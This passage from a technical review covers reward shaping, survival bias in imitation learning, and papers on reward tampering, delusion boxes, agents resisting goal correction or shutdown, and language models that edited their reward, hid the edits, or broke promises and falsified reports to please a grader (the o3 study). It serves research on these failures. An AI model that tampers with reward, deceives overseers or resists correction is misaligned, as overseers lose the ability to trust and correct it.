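The potentials of all the states in between cancel, and the agent can't change where it starts. If every terminal state has a potential of zero, the first term disappears too, and every policy's return changes by exactly −Φ(s₀). The ranking of all policies therefore stays the same, not just which one is best.

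The condition on terminal states matters in the pit example. Suppose the designer sets each state's potential to minus its distance from the goal, so the start has −10, the goal has 0 and the pit, on the far side of the start, has −11. Walking to the goal gains 10, which raises its score from −5 to 5. Stepping into the pit loses 1, which lowers its score from −1 to −2. The shaping has reversed the ranking, which happens to help here, but a badly chosen potential could also have made a harmful ending more attractive.

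If the designer follows the rule and sets the pit's potential to zero, both policies gain 10. Reaching the goal then scores 5 and jumping into the pit scores 9, so the pit is still better by 4 points. Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best under the original reward, so it keeps the designer's guidance from making things worse but can't repair a faulty original reward.

It also explains why a constant bonus can be harmless in one task and not in another. Giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1) adds a reward of c on every step, so in a task that never ends, a constant bonus is a potential-based reward. In a task with episodes, the terminal state would need the same potential as the others, but the rule requires its potential to be zero.

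Ng and colleagues also proved that any change without this form, apart from rescaling the rewards, may produce a worse policy in some task unless the designer knows more about how the task works. Other kinds of shaping, such as a small bonus for progress, may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to check.

A good potential can make learning much easier. The ideal potential for each state is the return that the best policy can expect from there. Knowing that return would mean having already solved the problem, but a designer can use rough estimates instead. In one test, Ng and colleagues had an agent cross a grid with a reward of −1 per step. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They set each square's potential to minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, so a square eight steps away had a potential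 of −10.

Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that this kind of shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. The agent can correct those estimates through experience. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the usefulness of the shaping depends on how the potentials compare with the agent's initial estimates and the task's own rewards, and that shifting the potentials by a constant can make it more useful.

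Researchers still apply the theorem to newer kinds of bonus. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) converted bonuses for curiosity-like behaviour into potential-based ones. This prevented the agent from settling on a worse policy in two small test environments.

Faults that shaping can't repair may be common. Knox, Allievi and colleagues, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight simple checks to the reward functions in published research on self-driving cars and found "near-universal flaws".

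### Imitation and the reward for staying alive

After the boat race, OpenAI suggested that agents could learn from human demonstrations, since most people would try to finish the course. The designer then wouldn't have to write a reward function. But some imitation methods still construct a reward internally, and its sign can cause the same biases.

Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, is one such method. A neural network called the discriminator takes a single step, consisting of a state and an action, and estimates the probability D that it came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent receives a higher reward for steps that resemble the expert's. Researchers commonly use one of two formulas for the reward, −log(1 − D) or log D. Both increase with D, but the first is never negative, so it rewards the agent for staying in the episode, while the second is never positive,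 so it penalizes the agent for staying.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows how the positive formula can reward an agent for not copying the expert. Suppose the expert goes from A to B to the goal, while the agent goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. The move from A to B makes up half of each route, so the discriminator gives it D = 1/2. The final move makes up half of the expert's route but only a quarter of the agent's, so it has D = 2/3. The expert never moves from B back to A, so that move has D = 0.

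With logarithms to base 10, the three rewards are about 0.30, 0.48 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77 and the detour 1.06. The agent scores better with the detour even though the discriminator correctly classifies the backward move as one the expert would never make.

A positive reward can also make a method look better than it is. In a simulated task called Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward, and the episode ends if it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator, which gave D = 0.5 for everything, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step. It saw no demonstrations but still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright is a large part of the task and a positive reward at every step favors it.

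Their remedy was to let the discriminator learn a reward for the terminal state too. Discriminator-Actor-Critic adds an extra state, marked with a flag, to the end of each finished episode. If its learned reward is rₐ, the return from the last real step onwards is

r(s_T, a_T) + γrₐ + γ²rₐ + … = r(s_T, a_T) + γrₐ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the learned reward for the extra state counts 99 times, so it can outweigh the rewards from a long detour. If the expert usually ends an episode by completing the task, the discriminator learns to associate the extra state with the expert and rewards the agent for reaching it. The agent earns little for reaching that state if the expert rarely ends an episode, because the discriminator can then tell the two apart. The researchers didn't use the formula on the right directly because training was less stable with it.

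The researchers tested Discriminator-Actor-Critic on two tasks with a simulated robot arm, which had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. People provided demonstrations using a virtual-reality headset and a hand controller. With the positive reward formula and no learned reward for the ending, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. Discriminator-Actor-Critic quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

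The algorithm also reused old experience to train both the agent and the discriminator, and needed about a tenth as many interactions with the environment on average. In standard simulated movement tasks with four demonstrations, it outperformed GAIL on every task within a million steps. That comparison is weaker evidence about bias than the robot-arm tests, because the two methods also used different learning algorithms.

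### Neutral rewards and several ways to finish

Discriminator-Actor-Critic uses the same extra state for every kind of ending. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) argued that this would cause trouble when an episode can end in either success or failure, because an agent that gets most of its reward from the extra state may not learn to tell the two apart.

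They proposed a neutral reward, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when a step looks more like the expert's than the agent's and negative when it looks more like the agent's. They illustrated it with a perfect discriminator that, under a positive formula, gives a reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other. An agent could follow the expert until the last step and then alternate between wrong and right actions forever. This loop beats finishing when γ > 1 − γ², which means γ above about 0.618. For a ten-step task with γ = 0.99, finishing earns a discounted total of 9.6 and the loop earns 54. If a wrong action earns −1 instead of 0, the loop earns only 8.2, less than finishing.

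Jena and colleagues tested the idea in five small grid worlds, with 1,000 demonstrations from a trained agent. Two of them, Empty and DoorKey, end only when the agent reaches the goal. The other three can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, opening the blue door ends the episode even if the agent hasn't opened the red one first. In DistShift, the agent has to reach the goal without touching lava. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent completed the task.

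| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Negative, with an untrained discriminator | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With the positive reward, the agents almost always failed and stayed in the environment until time ran out. With the negative reward, an agent could solve the Empty grid without learning anything from the demonstrations, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop losing points. In GoToDoor, the same untrained discriminator led the agent to the nearest door. Jena and colleagues report a 25% success rate for this case in their text, as expected from chance with four doors, but 38% in their table.

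The evidence against the positive reward is much stronger than the evidence for the neutral reward over the negative one. Each figure comes from 60 runs by agents trained with three random seeds, so the difference between 97% and 93% in GoToDoor amounts to two or three runs. Jena and colleagues also tested their own version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which, unlike the original, didn't reuse old experience. Its low score in GoToDoor fits their argument about multiple endings, but this change may have contributed.

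Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, found nearly the opposite ranking in six simulated movement tasks. With five demonstrations and the main algorithm, the positive reward worked in all six tasks, while the negative reward worked only in HalfCheetah and Reacher. The neutral reward worked in the same two, failed in three others, and gave inconsistent results in the last. Wang concluded that survival bias may be less widespread than researchers had thought, and that the bias from negative rewards is much more common.

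The choice of tasks explains much of the disagreement. In HalfCheetah and Reacher, every episode lasts a fixed number of steps, so adding a constant to the reward can't change the ranking of policies. In the other four, the episode can end early if the robot falls or leaves a permitted posture. A negative reward encourages the agent to fall, while a positive one encourages it to stay upright, as the designer wants. Jena and colleagues' grid worlds reward the agent for finishing quickly, so there the positive reward encourages the agent to delay when it should finish.

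Two of the other formulas that Wang tested come close to a direct test of the constant. The reward for each step is D, between 0 and 1, in one formula and e to the power D, between 1 and about 2.7, in the other, so under the second even the least expert-like step gets a reward of at least 1. The two formulas worked about equally well in HalfCheetah and Reacher. In Ant, a four-legged walking task that can end early, the agent trained with D matched the expert, while the one trained with the exponential version failed. Wang suspects that giving a reward of at least 1 for obviously wrong steps disrupts early learning.

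The neutral reward's failures are harder to explain, because it can be positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues had already noticed that an agent trained with the same formula often learns to end the episode early. At the start of training, the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert, so most of the agent's rewards are negative. Jena and colleagues' argument doesn't capture this, because it assumes a perfect discriminator that rewards every correct action from the beginning. The learning algorithm matters too. Wang switched to one that reuses old experience and found that the neutral reward worked very well in BipedalWalker, where its results had been inconsistent.

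## 2011–2026: changing the measure instead of the world

The imitation agents could lengthen or shorten an episode, but they couldn't access the program that computed their reward. An agent with that access can also use goal redefinition, which means making a goal easier to meet by changing the measure, the agent's own goal or its reading of the instruction. An early case was Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic, which falsified the record used to rate it.

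The cleaning robot could do all three. It alters the reward process if it covers the camera. It alters its own goal if it rewrites its software to count every outcome as perfect. It reinterprets the instruction if it takes "keep the room clean" to mean "keep rubbish out of the picture", because covering the lens then counts as doing the job. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) mentions a recent behaviour similar to this reinterpretation, in which language models present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

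### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents that can rewrite their own observations. The agents are variations on AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total utility.

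The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action and a program for the box. The box runs this program on each observation from the world and passes the result to the agent. The initial program leaves observations unchanged. The agent has no initial knowledge of the box, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to infer that the box exists.

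They compared four agents, which differ only in what they get utility from and how they weight the future.

| Agent | Source of utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in each observation | Makes it report the maximum reward, 1, at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show a goal achieved, the sooner the better | Makes it produce the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal |
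| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Makes it produce an easily predictable series |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | Avoids using it constantly, because its own program teaches it nothing about the world |

The agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Suppose it believes this with probability P and expects an average reward of r̄ without using the box. Programming the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the full reward in a world with no box. The reinforcement-learning agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

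P > 1/(2 − r̄).

With r̄ = 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. The threshold can be far lower for the goal-seeking agent, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If the real goal takes ten steps but three faked observations would satisfy it, faking is worth at least P/2³ and reaching the real goal is worth 1/2¹⁰, so the agent fakes the observations if P exceeds 1/128.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. However, their argument is only that such an agent has a reason to keep observing the real world. A knowledge-seeking robot would keep observing the room, but its utility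 function would not favour a clean room over a dirty one.

### Judging the future by the present goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would change its own goal. In the paper's example, a general-purpose agent plays chess through a text interface, typing its moves and receiving a reward between 0 and 1. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

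Suppose ten games remain and each win counts as 1. The agent will win six games if it keeps its goal but only one if it replaces the goal, because it will then have no reason to choose good moves. The table shows three ways of scoring these two options.

| Option | Games won | By the goal it has now | By the goal it will have then | By the goal it has now, assuming it will play as well as before |
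|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Replace it with "always 1" | 1 | 1 | 10 | 6 |

Everitt and colleagues call an agent realistic if it judges future outcomes by its present goal and correctly predicts how it will behave. This agent keeps its goal because 6 is more than 1. They call an agent hedonistic if it judges each outcome by the goal it will have at the time. This agent replaces its goal because 10 is more than 6. The last column shows an ignorant agent, which overlooks how a new goal would change its own play. It is indifferent between the options and may replace its goal by accident.

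Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of each result. A hedonistic agent can always act optimally by switching to a utility function that always returns 1, since 1 is the highest possible score at each step. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only change itself into versions that act equally well as judged by its original goal.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already argued that an agent of the realistic kind would not rewrite its utility function, but it assumed that the agent modifies itself only when doing so is strictly better. The 2016 proof drops this condition, so it also covers an agent that chooses arbitrarily between equally good options. It still assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do.

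Under the theorem, the agent keeps whatever goal it starts with, even if the designers got it wrong. A realistic agent would resist their attempts to correct the goal. If they had built it to learn its goal gradually, it might have a reason to modify itself to stop learning.

Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem also does not prevent tampering with the reward signal. If the chess agent's current goal is to receive a high reward, it can alter the chess program to report ten wins, which scores 10 by that same goal.

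*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, proposes a related principle called current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. The agent evaluates plans with its current reward function, even if it could install another. A cleaning robot built this way gains nothing by installing a function that always returns the maximum reward, because it judges that plan with its current function, which counts rubbish. It can still gain by covering its camera, which the reward tampering paper by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treats as a separate problem that needs its own design principle.

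### After the tampering succeeds

An agent that has secured the maximum reward might do nothing further, or it might defend what it has. Everitt and colleagues mention both possibilities for the hedonistic agent but don't settle exactly when each would occur.

The argument for an inert agent holds only if the new goal assigns the same utility to every outcome, including those in which the agent is off. At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 10 whether the agent runs or not, so it has no reason to resist being switched off, or to do anything else. If utility stops at shutdown, as it does in a terminal state, staying on is worth 10 and switching off is worth 0. The same tampering then produces an agent with a strong survival bias.

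Ring and Orseau reached the second outcome by letting the environment rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the code can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to report 0. The reinforcement-learning agent then receives a reward of 1 for exactly as long as its original code survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive.

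This agent can also defend itself, because it falsifies only the reward and still sees the rest of the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can't see threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might look for a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating before using the box.

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne considered an agent that must infer its goal from its observations. When people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward pleased them. According to Cohen and colleagues, no observation can refute this conclusion.

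For example, every picture the cleaning robot has taken may fit both the explanation that people reward a clean room and the explanation that they reward a clean picture. Covering the lens for a minute would help the robot tell them apart. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per picture and the robot gives the second explanation a probability of 20%. The robot loses at most 0.6 by running the test. If the second explanation is right, it gains 0.4 on every later picture, so the average gain over 1,000 pictures is 0.2 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 80. The designers could inspect the lens and withhold the reward, but every reward the robot has received would still fit the explanation that the reward itself is the goal.

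In an article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter argued that such an agent would never stop protecting its reward. In their example, a camera shows the agent its reward as a number. The agent could always use more energy to reduce the risk of damage to the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people who interfere.

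The arithmetic supports this for an agent that plans far ahead. Suppose it receives 1 per step until something breaks the channel, which happens with probability q at each step. The expected return is

1/(1 − γ(1 − q)).

With γ = 0.99, the return is about 50 if q is 1%, 91 if q is 0.1% and 100 if q is zero. Each further reduction in risk adds less than the last but still raises the return, so the agent keeps reducing the risk as long as protection doesn't lower its reward. With γ = 0.5, eliminating a 1% risk raises the return only from 1.98 to 2.

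The argument therefore holds only if the agent plans over a long horizon, can intervene, and can test its explanations without giving up much. The conclusion that it would endanger people also requires that it could acquire enough power to do so and would win a conflict with humans over resources.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including short planning horizons, imitation of people and aversion to risk. But in a 2026 talk, *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen argued that the solutions seem to inevitably make a system less capable. A robot that ignores everything beyond the next few steps has little reason to guard its camera, but it also can't plan a long task.

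### Language models that edited their own reward

In *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model that had learned mild forms of gaming would go on to tamper with its reward. They used a "curriculum" of training environments, each with an opportunity to cheat. In the earliest, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished.

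In the last environment, the model had access to a version of its own code and could edit the part that determined its reward. The researchers never trained it in this environment, so any tampering had to come from what it had learned in the others.

The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and hid the tampering in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never attempted it in 100,000 trials. The first model's rate would have produced about 137 cases in that many trials, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

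The researchers also tried to remove the behaviour. Adding training meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless didn't significantly change the rate of tampering. Training it not to flatter users reduced tampering substantially, but it remained more common than in the model that had never been trained on the curriculum.

To make tampering possible, the researchers rewarded dishonest behaviour, told the model it was in training, and gave it a hidden scratchpad for planning. Anthropic made no claim about how often models would tamper in ordinary use. The results are also weak evidence that the model cared mainly about reward, because it left its reward alone in more than 99.8% of trials. The experiment shows only that a habit of gaming can spread to the reward function itself.

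### Whether reward becomes the goal

The theoretical arguments are about agents defined as maximising reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that training with reward doesn't usually produce such an agent. Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses the reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both.

Turner's argument is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network to make it more likely to repeat actions that led to high reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to that action, and these are probably about rubbish and bins. The robot has never acted to get the button pressed, so training hasn't strengthened any tendency to do that.

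Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that pursue it, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that care about it above all.

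Turner also argues that a robot that cares about rubbish would leave the button alone. It would foresee that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press, until it no longer cared about rubbish. The same reasoning stops Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent from changing its goal, except that the robot's present goal is a clean room rather than a high reward.

Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward but doubts that practical training leads to anything like AIXI. The dispute with Cohen and colleagues is therefore mainly about whether their premises describe real systems. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The questioner asked for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter.

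Turner's original argument is harder to apply to language models. The robot had no thoughts about reward that the button could strengthen, but a language model has learned about reward, graders and AI training from text before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since conceded that training could strengthen such thoughts, but still expects that models won't spontaneously come to value reward above everything else.

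### The grader against the user in OpenAI's o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests how far models follow their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. When the grader rewards what users want, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows users. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured how the models' behaviour changed.

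Stating the grader's preference in the prompt can fail, because capable models may recognise that they are being tested. One model decided to follow the users because it reasoned that graders would reward this. The researchers instead trained the models on invented articles, memos and style guides, about 4,600 for each belief. These documents described what the grader or someone else preferred but never showed an AI system acting on that preference, because the model might then have simply copied the behaviour.

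Changing one belief at a time gave misleading results. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. The researchers solved this by giving two authorities opposite preferences.

One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the gap is

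R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified all three. The grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 percentage points when the grader and users disagreed. But on the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to its weak training and to the original model's existing preference for the grader. Comparisons between stages of the same model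 are more reliable than a single gap, because any bias in the documents affects every stage.

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so none of the checkpoints was the version of o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions of disagreement.

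On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The gaps among the other three authorities changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to everything they read. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less consistent on some others, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

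The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 runs.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
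|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one late run, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader ran unit tests and that stopping honestly would make them fail. It promised never to use the tool, then used it. The late checkpoint also showed the larger effect in a second test, where the model could finish its task by falsifying a report to a regulator.

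These results contradict a strong reading of Turner's argument, that training never makes a model act on its beliefs about reward. The condition in which the grader rewards honesty comes closest to Turner's own definition, because the late checkpoint kept its promise in 91% of runs, even though this left the task unfinished. But the early checkpoint also kept its promise in 76% of runs in that condition. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both checkpoints more honest, whatever they believed about the grader.

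Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect in other models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks where they learned to edit the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had probably learned something broader than editing tests.

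Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from the internal representations of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic found that the model represents easily exploited environments differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests that it was using that representation to earn reward.

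The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues tested several other explanations for the increase, such as later checkpoints remembering the documents better, and found that none accounted for it.

Their definition of reward-seeking includes models that please the grader only to achieve something else, such as avoiding modification. The experiments therefore don't settle Turner's narrower claim that models won't come to value reward for its own sake. Once the grader lost its influence, a model that valued approval in itself might try to take over the reward process, while one that used approval as a means would have no further reason to behave as the grader wanted.

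## 2016: a proof that the reward range decides whether an agent seeks death

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent protected its own code because it received a positive reward only while the code survived. With negative rewards, the same reasoning can lead an agent to end its own existence. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that an idealised agent avoids certain death if its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative.

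### How AIXI weighs possible worlds

The proof concerns AIXI, the idealised agent on which Ring and Orseau based theirs. Marcus Hutter defined it to maximise its expected total of discounted rewards. In each cycle it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. To favour simpler environments, AIXI gives each one a starting weight of

w = 2^(−K),

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. An environment with a 100-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 110 bits. After each percept, AIXI uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the environments that predicted it best.

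AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI already values actions likely to reduce its uncertainty, because what it learns can raise its later rewards. Other agents may do better in a particular environment, but none has a higher expected reward under AIXI's weights.

Martin and colleagues also studied a simpler agent called AIμ, which knows the true environment, μ, from the start.

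### Missing probability as death

The probabilities of all possible next percepts normally add up to 1, but in the environments AIXI considers, they may add up to less. A function that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. The shortfall arises because some programs stop producing output, for instance when they get stuck in an endless loop. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so AIXI can't exclude them.

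Suppose that after a certain action, an environment shows a light on with probability 0.5 and a light off with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.2 belongs to no percept at all. In general, the shortfall of an environment ν after a history h and an action a is

L = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over all possible percepts e.

Martin and colleagues interpret L as the probability that the agent dies at that step. AIXI chooses each action based on a history that ends in a percept, so if no percept arrives, it can never act again. This definition covers any sequence of death probabilities, because there is always a semimeasure with exactly those shortfalls.

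Another way to model death is as a state that the agent can never leave, where it receives the same percept forever. Theorem 5 proves that the two models are equivalent if this "death percept" has a reward of zero. In the example, the death percept gets the missing probability of 0.2, so the probabilities add up to 1 again. Every history without a death percept keeps its probability and rewards, and death percepts add nothing to a policy's value because their reward is zero. Every policy therefore has the same value in both models, so an agent that maximises value behaves the same way in both.

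AIXI thus treats death as worth zero, although its definition doesn't include that number and AIXI needs no explicit concept of death. Textbooks also give terminal states a value of zero, but in that case the designer decides which states are terminal.

The equivalence depends on how AIXI adds up its rewards. The original definition for an unlimited future counted only the rewards in histories that never end. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed the problem with this in *On the Computability of AIXI*, using an example with two actions. One action earns a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other earns a reward of 0.01, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the original definition, the first action has a value of 0, so the agent chooses the second. Martin and colleagues use a later definition that counts every reward the agent receives before the end.

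### The sign of the rewards

Theorems 7 and 8 are about AIμ, the agent that knows its environment. Suppose it stands on a cliff and can either stay away from the edge, which earns 0.6 at every step, or jump, which means certain death. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 and jumping is worth 0, so the agent stays. The designer then subtracts 1 from every reward, which moves the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Staying now earns −0.4 per step and is worth −4, while jumping is still worth 0, so the agent jumps.

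Both proofs use the fact that an action leading to certain death has a value of 0. No percept can occur after death, so every term in the action's value has a probability of zero. For Theorem 7, Martin and colleagues assume that no reward is negative and that at least one available action has a nonzero value. That value must be positive, so the agent prefers this action to death. For Theorem 8, they assume that all rewards are negative. Any action that leaves a chance of another percept then has a negative value, so an action that leads to certain death is the best one available.

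Martin and colleagues describe the second case as a reward range from −1 to 0, but the proof requires every reward to be strictly below zero. If the agent could earn exactly 0 forever by staying away from the edge, staying and jumping would have equal value.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when an agent can die, because a living agent receives the constant at every step and a dead one doesn't. The same problem arises in tasks with episodes of different lengths. Researchers usually treat such a shift in the reward range as harmless, but Leike and Hutter note that one can multiply all rewards by a positive number and add a constant without changing the best policy only if the environment's probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying by a positive number is still harmless here, because death remains worth zero.

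The designer can restore the usual rule by adding an explicit death state to the model and shifting its reward along with the others. If that reward falls from 0 to −1, death is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, and the agent stays away from the edge under both scales.

| Range of rewards | Stay away from the edge | Jump, with no percept afterwards | Jump, with a death state on the same scale |
|---|---|---|---|
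| 0 to 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | −4 | 0 | −10 |

Both theorems cover only death that is certain and immediate. An agent with positive rewards may still accept a risk of death if the possible reward is large enough. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a "perilous" environment with one action that safely gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. They weight the first reward by 1/2, the second by 1/4 and so on. Always choosing the safe action is then worth 1, and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If the risky action gave a reward of more than 3, the agent would take the 50% risk at every step.

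### What a surviving agent comes to believe

Unlike AIμ, which knows how dangerous each action is, AIXI has to estimate the danger from experience. Theorem 9 proves that if the true environment is safe, AIXI's estimate of its probability of death falls towards zero. Theorems 10 and 11 show that much the same happens in a dangerous environment.

The argument uses a safe twin of the true environment, in which the same percepts have probabilities scaled up to add to 1. For the environment with the light, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375. Every percept after a risky step is more likely in the twin, so it shifts the agent's belief towards the twin. Only the agent's death could count as evidence for the dangerous environment, but the agent cannot learn from it once dead. Theorem 10 states that the agent's belief in the true environment can therefore never rise relative to its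 belief in the safe twin.

For example, suppose the true risk of death is 10% at every step, and the agent starts by giving the dangerous environment and its safe twin equal weight, so it estimates the risk at 5%. Each step it survives multiplies the odds that it is in the dangerous environment by 0.9. After 50 steps those odds are about 0.005 to 1, and its estimate of the risk is 0.05%. The true risk is still 10%, and only about one agent in 200 would have survived that long.

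Theorem 11 extends this from two environments to all the environments AIXI considers. Along the sequence of actions AIXI takes, its estimate of the probability of dying at the next step approaches zero. The proof uses a known limit on AIXI's prediction errors. If AIXI were in the safe twin, the expected total of its squared errors would be finite, so the errors would shrink to zero. Any history of survival is at least as likely in the twin as in the true environment, so the same limit applies in the true environment. If the risk of death stays at 10%, the agent will almost certainly die long before its estimate gets close to zero, so the theorem then describes what the agent would believe if it survived. The proof also relies on AIXI's particular starting weights and doesn't hold for every Bayesian agent.

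AIXI may still expect to die if it does something new. On the cliff, with positive rewards, it stays away from the edge and receives the same percepts whether the fall would be deadly or harmless, so nothing it sees can change its belief about jumping. To become confident that it can't die, it would have to take risks and survive them.

The same limit applies to what AIXI learns about rewards. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions but generally not of those it avoids. With badly chosen starting weights, it may stick to an arbitrary policy as long as that policy's expected rewards stay well above zero. It could avoid a harmless action forever because it initially overestimated the danger.

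More adventurous agents have the opposite problem. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents that are certain to eventually approach the best possible performance in any environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. Sooner or later it either destroys itself or becomes incapacitated, which in this paper means that it can no longer destroy itself.

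### Negative rewards as a tripwire

Martin and colleagues connect their theorems to the shutdown problem, which arises when an agent's drive to preserve itself leads it to resist being switched off. For an agent like AIμ, the reward range sets the strength of that drive, so they suggest designers could use the range to build a tripwire, a mechanism that stops an AI system before it becomes dangerous.

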